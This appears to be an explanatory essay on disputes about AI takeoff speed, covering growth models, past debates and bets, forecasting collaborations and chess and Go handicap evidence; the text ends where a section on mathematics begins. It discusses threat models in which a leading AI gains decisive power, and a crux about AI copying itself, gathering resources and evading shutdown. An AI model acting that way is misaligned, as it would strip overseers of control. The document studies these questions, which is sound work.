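# Disagreements about AI takeoff that measurement may not settle

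## What takeoff means and which four questions divide people

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Such systems could do AI research and so help build their successors, and people disagree widely about how fast AI would improve after that.

The case for a very fast takeoff goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the argument as a question about the return on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence.

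Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something that intelligence cannot supply. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to make more capable AI, and Good's explosion is only one possible result. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work and where the gains soon fizzle out.

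*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* shows how far apart the well-known positions are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects an explosion, a sudden jump in ability even without self-improvement, and a world in which a few systems hold most of the capability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expects an explosion, but without a sudden jump. He expects the economy to double in about a year along the way and capable systems to be widespread. The economist Robin Hanson expects no explosion, but still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months. The sceptical position is that a doubling will take years or longer.

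### The growth equation

Much recent modelling starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises the level of technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. In models of AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of useful work a program does with a given amount of computing power. L is research labour, and δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects the effort that researchers duplicate when they work at the same time. With λ at 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, reflects how new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. With β at 0.5 and a fixed staff, every doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about 29 per cent.

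Progress by a fixed human staff therefore slows down, and steady growth needs more and more researchers. Over the long run, each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of efficiency, where r is the ratio λ/β. So economists can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

Now let AI supply the labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals computing power C multiplied by A. Putting that into the equation gives

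dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A shows that, with computing power fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, each improvement comes more slowly than the last. Self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, with hardware and human labour fixed, is what people mean by a software intelligence explosion. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. The dividing line is at 1 on either definition.)

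Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, find that when labour is the only input, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. To see how the two sides differ, suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and λ is 0.6, with β at 0.5 in one case and 0.75 in the other.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
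|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| 3rd | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| 5th | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| 10th | 6.4 months | 30.6 months |
| All ten together | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

If the doubling times in the middle column continued forever, they would add up to just under fifteen years, so efficiency in the model would reach infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this singular growth and doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen. The model would stop fitting before that date, and people disagree about how far it would hold.

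The value of r does not fix the speed of takeoff, though, because it leaves out the jump in pace when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden put that jump at a factor of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, and assume that software efficiency has lately doubled every three months. If an eightfold jump is added to the right-hand column, where progress slows down, efficiency doubles twenty times, a gain of about a millionfold, before the pace falls back to its level before the jump. Those doublings take two years, instead of the five they would take at the earlier pace. People who expect r to be below 1 cannot infer from that alone that takeoff will be gentle.

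### The four disputed questions

People mostly look to a theory of takeoff for an idea of how much warning they will get. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the stakes by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on a reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Technology can speed up this way while legislatures, courts and human brains do not. Four questions bear on the amount of warning, and each is a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's mind about a larger question.

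People disagree about how far useful intelligence can rise. The growth equation has no ceiling, but presumably there is one in reality. Ord lists several things that might set it: the limits of intelligence itself, the best that a given amount of matter and energy allows, the limits of silicon chips or of neural networks, or what the training data can teach. A flaw in the AI that starts the process might set it lower still. If the ceiling is low, takeoff ends with systems not far beyond those people have already tested. If it is high, experience with one year's systems could be a poor guide to the next year's.

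A second dispute concerns research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue and interpreting the results. In the equation, L counts researchers of equal ability, so Ord remarks that the model describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence. It doesn't specify how much a researcher with better judgment than any human would contribute. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. If such steep returns to ability continue beyond the best human, a single new model inside one company could sharply speed up progress, and outsiders would see no sign of it beforehand. If the returns flatten, progress would depend more on chips and electricity, which outsiders can at least try to count.

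People also disagree about what limits self-improvement. AI research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments need computing power. Economists call two inputs complements when a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Davidson and Houlden give labour a weight α, between 0 and 1, and the remaining weight to experimental computing power, which changes λ to λα. Setting α to one half in the accelerating column of the table lowers r from 1.2 to 0.6, so there is no longer an explosion. Time can also be a limit. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds, for rewriting the program that steers a model, through months, for a better training method, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. The world would have years of warning if takeoff required new factories, but perhaps only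 months if software were enough.

The last dispute is about how far a lead in AI becomes a lead in power over other companies and states. If the leader has begun to move at ten times the old pace, a rival six months behind is missing what used to be five years of progress. A lead that large might give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate all rivals. Whether it does depends on armies, factories, secrecy and how rivals respond, none of which appears in the equation. If it does, everyone except the leader has to act before the gap opens. If leads convert poorly into power, rivals and governments can still respond after they have seen what the new systems do.

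### Why evidence may not reach these questions

Most of the relevant data end at human level. Past estimates of r come from periods in which people did nearly all the research. Cunningham and colleagues apply such estimates to AI by assuming that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing power all add to a single quantity of research effort. This is a reasonable start, but they write that the returns to intelligence, and the differences between human and AI researchers, are poorly understood. Machines passed people long ago at some well-defined tasks, which provides data from above the human range, but those data do not directly show how much superhuman judgment would help in an open-ended research programme.

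Even within the human range, several curves can fit the same observations. In the table, the accelerating and slowing cases differ by about two months at the second doubling. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that AI software as a whole becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year and another that it becomes ten times as efficient. These correspond to doubling times of roughly 6.5 and 3.5 months. A constant error would cancel out when comparing successive doublings, but nobody has shown that the error is constant, and figures for the computing power behind models since 2024 are also uncertain. Better instruments would help but would not remove the problem entirely, because Ord proves that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

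The third obstacle is timing. To find out whether research without human researchers sustains its own acceleration, someone has to run such research, and by then takeoff has started. Measurements may also arrive too slowly to be useful. METR, an outside evaluator, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was already speeding up research at a leading AI company. The assessment took eleven weeks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). After the eightfold jump that Davidson and Houlden consider typical, software efficiency would double nearly seven times in eleven weeks, a gain of about a hundredfold.

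These obstacles do not affect every question equally, and it helps to sort unknowns into three grades.

Some quantities could be measured today by someone with the right access, but have not been. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running models as researchers, although the companies could presumably work it out from their own accounts. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues still did not know how large a part of research spending this was. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to see how well one replaces the other. Because that would be expensive, they offer a cheap alternative, which is asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the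 researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

Other quantities can be measured only during takeoff because they do not exist before then. One is the productivity of a researcher with better judgment than any human. Another is the value of β after software has improved a thousandfold, which could differ considerably from its current value. This kind of evidence comes late, but it could still be useful if somebody has decided beforehand what result would be a reason to stop.

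A few things are not measurable at all. If AI progress levels off far above human ability, observers could see the plateau and test particular explanations for it by trying new chips or new algorithms. But repeated failures would not prove that they had reached the limit of intelligence itself rather than the limit of everything tried so far. Counterfactuals can't be measured either. If the leading company or country does come to dominate, nobody can rerun history with a quicker rival. On these questions, people have to rely on analytic arguments, which use definitions, models, bounds or analogies instead of new observations of the thing in dispute.

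None of the four questions falls wholly into one grade. The dispute over what limits self-improvement probably has the largest share that companies could measure now, since they trade labour against computing power every week. For research taste, one can compare better and worse human researchers today, but anything beyond the best of them can't be measured until takeoff. The height of the ceiling is harder to measure. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI takes over the research, though they say this involves a fair amount of guesswork. For power, there are historical technological leads to study, but none was a lead in intelligence itself.

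## Four attempts to find evidence that would settle the dispute, 2008 to 2026

People who disagree about takeoff have repeatedly tried to find evidence that both sides would accept. Four of these attempts are well documented: a debate in 2008, a search for bets in 2021, a two-month project with forecasters in 2023, and a set of interviews with AI researchers, published in 2026.

### Economic growth or the human brain

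Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Hanson used historical growth rates as evidence. He estimated that the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years while people lived by foraging, and about every thousand years once they farmed. Since industry arrived, world output has doubled about every fifteen years. The growth rate had jumped twice, by a factor of roughly 250 and then by roughly 60. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to weeks or months, as he forecast. Hanson expected this jump to resemble the earlier ones, with many people and firms contributing and trading with each other, rather than a single machine overtaking everyone else.

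In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky took his evidence from the evolution of the brain. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, natural selection should have needed far longer for the later steps than for the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he concluded that returns did not fall off steeply, at least up to the human level. Hominids also could not redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could use every gain to improve its own design, so he argued that an AI should improve on a much steeper curve.

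The argument is suggestive but loose. It depends on the two steps being comparable in size, which nobody has a scale to check. Selection for intelligence may also have grown stronger along the way, which would hide an increase in difficulty. Yudkowsky himself calls the short version "incredibly oversimplified".

Each man had a reason to reject the other's reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to a new one. Yudkowsky replied that farming, science and computers all raised growth without letting anyone enlarge a brain or speed up a neuron, so the growth record leaves out the kind of change in dispute. Hanson could use the same fact to support his own view. Growth sped up enormously, twice, while brains stayed as they were, so something other than brains must have caused most of the increase. Large-brained humans also multiplied very slowly for a very long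 time after they first appeared.

No new observation was likely to decide between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because they agreed about most of the facts and disagreed about which precedents AI resembles. Hanson's reference class has only two jumps and Yudkowsky's has only one lineage, and neither class will gain members before takeoff.

Yudkowsky wanted to look for the underlying mechanism instead of making comparisons. His illustration (though not, he says, his analogy) was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The key quantity was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At a k of 1.0006, the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late and slowed the reaction. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached that value on their own, the count would have doubled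 every tenth of a second. Fermi could calculate this difference because he understood uranium, but someone who only watched the graph would have had no warning of it.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands minds that well. He proposed instead that each side write down its curve for the return on investing in intelligence and say which historical observations would rule it out. The growth equation is a curve of this kind, but estimates of r are still consistent with both outcomes.

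### A bet on a mathematics contest

The second attempt began in September 2021, when Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. The two men then spent an evening looking for a future event to bet on. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), mostly records why they failed.

Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that an earlier system could probably do almost as well at anything a world-changing AI can do. Yudkowsky again compared brains, saying that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano's answer, in his essay, was that AI developers, unlike evolution, are selecting for usefulness, so they will find the useful intermediate steps. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting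 for, the example shows that a small change to one kind of mind can produce another that handles vastly more subjects. He argued that AI developers might stumble on a change like that too.

Betting on the dispute was difficult because the two forecasts looked much the same until very late. Yudkowsky's main expectation was that the world economy would keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone, because regulation would keep earlier systems out of most of the economy. Christiano could collect on a bet during an economic boom, but Yudkowsky could not collect if he was right, because everyone would be dead.

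Yudkowsky also spread his near-term forecasts very widely. Shortly after OpenAI released Codex, an early coding assistant, Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. A forecast that wide makes it difficult for either side to win a bet.

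Christiano and Yudkowsky could not agree on a metric either. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

Past events did not settle the dispute either. Yudkowsky thought that the Go program AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's expectation of smooth, piecemeal progress. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been much more wrong than right. He was willing to accept that the real disagreement might have no near-term consequences, but said that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim credit when events turned out surprising.

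In a later exchange, in November, Christiano and Yudkowsky did give different probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Christiano (2022) recorded both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put less than 8 per cent on an AI winning gold in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and less than 4 per cent on an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put at least 16 per cent on gold.

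Christiano worked out the stakes in bits, the unit of information. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a medal would gain Yudkowsky one bit of credit. No medal would gain Christiano only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities for that outcome were close, at 92 per cent for Christiano and 84 for Yudkowsky. Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano withdrew that as advice because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

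AI systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, and models from OpenAI and Google reached gold in July 2025. There was some doubt about the terms of the bet, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025, while Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. Christiano noted this difference on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market eventually resolved to yes, which Christiano confirmed, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

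Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradual increases in model size. He also wrote that theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate and that few people had invested in it, so a surprise there would not bear on whether progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields, which was the main thing he and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

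The circumstances made the result even harder to interpret. By 2025 the winners were language models from two of the richest AI developers, so the field was no longer neglected. Silver one year and gold the next is roughly the kind of climb that Christiano's general view predicts, even though he had the date wrong. Yudkowsky had never said that a medal was likely. The bet showed that Christiano had underrated how fast AI would get good at mathematics, but it was much weaker evidence about which of them had the better theory of what comes afterwards. One commenter on Christiano's page admitted to having lost track of which theories had produced the disagreement.

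### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Two people might fail to find good bets through bad luck or bad temper. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, made a similar attempt with 22 people and professional moderators. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the result of this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. That is a different question from takeoff, but their answers depended heavily on takeoff.

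The eleven sceptics had all taken part in an earlier tournament run by the institute, and nine of them were superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Both groups worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which both tried to summarise the other's view and then to think of events that would change their minds.

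The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them, mainly for reasons other than the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected.

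Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For the most promising ones, everyone estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the medians for four of these cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: sceptics | Chance of event: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned |
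|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1.0% | 25% |
| Computing power needed for top performance in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% | 0.30% | 32% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 2% | 10% | 0.21% | 30% |
| US economy grows by 4% a year or more on average from 2023 | 10% | 25% | 0.10% | 25% |

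The second and third rows come close to describing takeoff. If either event happened, the median sceptic would double or triple a very small estimate, the median concerned participant would also become more worried, and the two would still be about 30 percentage points apart. Economic growth, which people often propose as an early sign, would not change the median participant's estimate in either group.

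The first row was the best crux that the project found. The median result came from a pair of participants given the aliases Blake, a sceptic at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators do find these abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5 per cent while Blake barely moves, and the gap grows to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael comes down to 19.4 per cent and the gap shrinks to about 19. Blake puts the chance that evaluators will find them at 15 per cent and Yael puts it at 31.5 per cent, which Rosenberg and colleagues pool into 22 per cent. Weighting the two gaps by that figure gives an expected reduction of about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues, who score the change on a logarithmic scale, report a slightly larger reduction of 1.2 points, or 5 per cent of the disagreement.

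Even this small reduction depends on pooling the two forecasts. If Yael's 31.5 per cent is the right probability, the expected gap in 2030 is the same as in 2023. The gap narrows only if the crux event does not happen and Yael becomes less worried.

An expected change of 5 per cent is an average over outcomes that push in opposite directions, so events could still move people further. But people who are very confident must think a large change in their view is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance of ever being persuaded that it is above 1 per cent. Given their own estimates, sceptics should expect most future evidence to support their view.

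The most informative question for each group was whether its own kind of experts would change their minds. The sceptics' experts were superforecasters, and the concerned group's were five well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend. Learning the alignment researchers' conclusions would not change the median sceptic's view, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to widen the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant more than the answer to any other question on the list.

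Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking. But when asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether AI would become vastly more capable after matching people, and whether that capability would turn into power. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, lists the long delay the sceptics expected between AI matching people and displacing them as still unexplained.

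Hanson's and Yudkowsky's reference classes also reappeared. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this reliance on theory was to be expected, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued more fully that the burden of proof lies with those who predict such a break.

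### What AI researchers said would change their minds

People who do AI research for a living might agree more than superforecasters, most of whom have never trained a large model. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, who would get to use such systems, what the dangers were, and what governments should do. The interviewers often asked participants what evidence would change their minds.

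The researchers agreed on a lot. Seventeen described much the same path, in which coding assistants improve until they can do research on their own. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

The interviewed researchers disagreed about whether steady improvement would be enough. Those at the leading companies mostly thought it would be. Academics more often expected large obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome, and they were more doubtful about explosive growth. The obstacles researchers usually named were computing power, which came up in eleven interviews, and the difficulty of judging which ideas are good. The dispute about research taste also came up, as fifteen researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out and often expected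 having ideas to be harder for AI.

Both sides offered explanations for the disagreement. One researcher with company experience attributed the optimism to watching progress from the inside and seeing one objection after another turn out to be false. One academic said that colleagues regard scepticism as a sign of knowledge, and another participant said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks looking like a crackpot. The doubters answered that companies have investors to impress. These explanations may all be true, but they don't help decide who is right. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, so the split could exist even if working there changed nobody's mind.

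The evidence the researchers asked for was mostly near-term. Eight pointed to better coding, often citing METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete without help. Five wanted demonstrations that AI could do research by itself, and the examples still included success in mathematics contests, only weeks after the gold medals. But nearly everybody expected coding to improve first. According to Field and colleagues, predictions diverged only after the point where AI becomes an autonomous developer, so both sides expected the early milestones.

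Some evidence may never reach the doubters. Half of the twenty researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to reserve models that can speed up AI research for internal use. If companies do this, people inside them could become more certain while academics see no new evidence.

In a discussion of red lines, the thresholds meant to trigger a response from governments, a forecasting researcher among the participants said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger people are worried about. Bets have the same problem. Anyone can check whether a gold medal was won, but the result is only loosely related to what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about.

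### Were the people or the questions badly chosen?

After the institute's 2022 tournament, critics said that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. The 2023 project was partly an attempt to answer this criticism. The sceptics read the standard case for concern, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments is a poor explanation for the lack of movement in their views.

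A stronger complaint about the participants is that the institute recruited its sceptics from people who had already been through a tournament that included AI risk and ended it with estimates below 1 per cent, so it chose people whom such arguments had already failed to persuade. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested or approved many of the participants on the other side. Such a study can explain why committed opponents disagree, but it probably understates how far an undecided person would shift. Selection is a bigger problem for the interviews, because Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and only 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through recommendations and their own contacts.

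There are also good reasons to doubt the questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. Some were badly worded. Both groups cared about whether AI systems with very different goals would all come to seek resources and resist shutdown, but two questions on that subject scored zero. Rosenberg and colleagues also never asked what participants would think if several of the events happened together. A sceptic who would not be persuaded by AI writing its own successors, or by efficiency rising a hundredfold in a month, might reconsider if both happened.

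The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that better questions may exist, but doubts that any single one could reduce disagreement much. It argues that if a question existed that would largely settle a big disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. This seems too pessimistic. In an invented example from the institute's full report, one person is at 1 per cent and another at 40. They agree almost completely about what explosive economic growth by 2030 would mean, and differ only over whether it will happen. Waiting until 2030 would remove nearly all of their disagreement.

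That example requires a dispute that depends on something due to happen soon. As far as anyone has found, the dispute about takeoff mostly doesn't. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts diverged late in the course of AI development, the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about what would happen after AI had surpassed human experts, and the interviewed researchers disagreed about what would happen once it could work alone. Better participants and questions would probably have closed more than 5 per cent of the gap, but they could not have made the decisive events happen sooner. The four attempts also drew on overlapping circles of people, so they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than four unconnected studies would be.

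Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have gone somewhat better. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent said it was complicated, in some cases because the joint studies had shown where each side's theory held. Those scholars had divided a large dispute into questions small enough to test. Parts of the takeoff dispute can be divided in the same way, starting with how far a machine can surpass the best human at a single well-defined task.

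## How far above human skill a system can go: board games and mathematics

Chess is a good place to start, because its players share a scale of skill. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. A draw counts as half a point for each side. If one player's rating is D points higher, the expected ratio of that player's points to the opponent's is

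odds = 10^(D/400)

A rating lead of 400 therefore means odds of ten to one, or about 91 per cent of the points scored in games. A lead of 100 means odds of 1.8 to one, or 64 per cent, and a lead of 800 means odds of a hundred to one.

Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and that the odds in a match are the ratio of the two players' strengths. Progress in computer chess that people describe as linear can therefore also be correctly described as exponential. If a program gains 40 points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a factor of about 1.26 each year. The odds are ten times as good after ten years and a hundred times as good after twenty. The same ambiguity affects most measures of AI ability.

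### Ratings and perfect play

Magnus Carlsen leads the human rating list for December 2026 with 2804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind. Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, was rated about 3650 on a leading computer list in November. Taken at face value, the 846-point gap gives Stockfish odds of about 130 to one, so Carlsen could expect about three draws and no wins in 200 games.

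The exact figure is unreliable because people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings come from separate pools of opponents. Ratings also depend on which games a list covers. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates the same version of Stockfish at 4093 in one chess variant with shuffled starting pieces and at 3829 in another. Nobody doubts that programs are far ahead of people, but the gap could easily be a few hundred points larger or smaller than 846.

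Nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play. Computers have worked out the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces on the board, but a game starts with 32. The Computer Chess Index (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It rates successive versions of Stockfish at three speeds of play. Between November 2018 and January 2026, Stockfish gained 424 points in the fastest games but only 272 in the slowest. In the slowest games it gained about 50 points a year until mid-2023 and about 17 a year after that. One explanation is that Stockfish is running out of room to improve. Given enough time, even the older versions make few mistakes, so a better version has less to exploit.

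Draws complicate this explanation. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports that a January 2026 version of Stockfish drew 62 per cent of 27,000 games against other programs and lost 5 per cent. Most experts believe that chess is a draw when neither side makes a mistake. Suppose they are right, and a perfect player would win one game in ten against Stockfish and draw the rest. It would score 55 per cent, so its rating would be only about 35 points higher. Ratings near the top are close together because a draw is fairly easy to hold, so they could level off while a good deal of skill is still left to gain.

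### What a handicap measures

A rating shows how often the better player wins when both sides start with equal resources. In a handicap match, the stronger side gives up pieces until the match is even, and the size of the handicap shows how much material its extra skill can make up for. This is closer to what people want to know about takeoff, since a very capable system might start with less money, fewer chips or fewer allies than its rivals.

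Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program built on a neural network, and volunteers have adapted it to play games that it starts with pieces missing. The results in the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In the last row, Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight.

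| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time for the human player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
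| Queen for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost by 14 points to 20 |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, which several other grandmasters also tried. In the long games that Leela played without one of its rooks, it moved at blitz speed on a single home computer and played up to twelve opponents at once.

A chess program designed to play against perfect replies is no use when it starts without a rook, because it rates every move as losing and has no basis for choosing the moves that are hardest to answer. The adapted Leela models its opponent as a player just good enough to score 50 per cent at that handicap. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in such games keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best moves, and that the side with less material must often give up even more to do it.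 Leela wins by making the position so complicated that its opponent eventually makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it at rook odds with a score below 97 per cent on a measure of accuracy based on Stockfish's analysis.

The handicap that skill can overcome depends on how many mistakes the opponent makes. Against a perfect opponent with an extra rook, no amount of skill would help. The opponent's thinking time also makes a large difference. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that playing at 90 minutes instead of three lowers Leela's rating by about 600 points at rook odds. In the slower games, it estimates that a human rated about 2400 would break even against Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even against Leela without a knight. With an extra knight, Carlsen would presumably win a slow match against Leela, though with equal pieces he would have almost no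 chance against a top program.

Handicap play has also kept improving while ordinary ratings have nearly levelled off. The Leela project expects its handicap versions to keep improving much faster than programs can in standard chess. This supports the suspicion that ratings have levelled off partly because so many chess games end in draws. Programs still had much room to improve at beating imperfect opponents from a bad position.

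Go has no shared rating list for people and programs, so handicaps are the best measure of the gap between them. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both without a handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, a leading Go program, and received a two-stone handicap. According to Yangcheng Evening News's *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026, in Chinese), the two stones gave him a lead of about 17 points. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

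Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, as Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats an AI* (2026, in Chinese) reports. Like the winners in Jerusalem, he kept things simple, avoiding fights and protecting his lead. The result surprised people in the Go world because KataGo had easily beaten other professionals at two stones. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but under those time limits the gap between KataGo and the best human seems to be around two stones, compared with the nine a strong club player might give a beginner.

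### Four mathematical results from 2026

Mathematics has no opponents or ratings, so AI is compared with what mathematicians had already proved. In 2026, AI went beyond that on four well-known problems.

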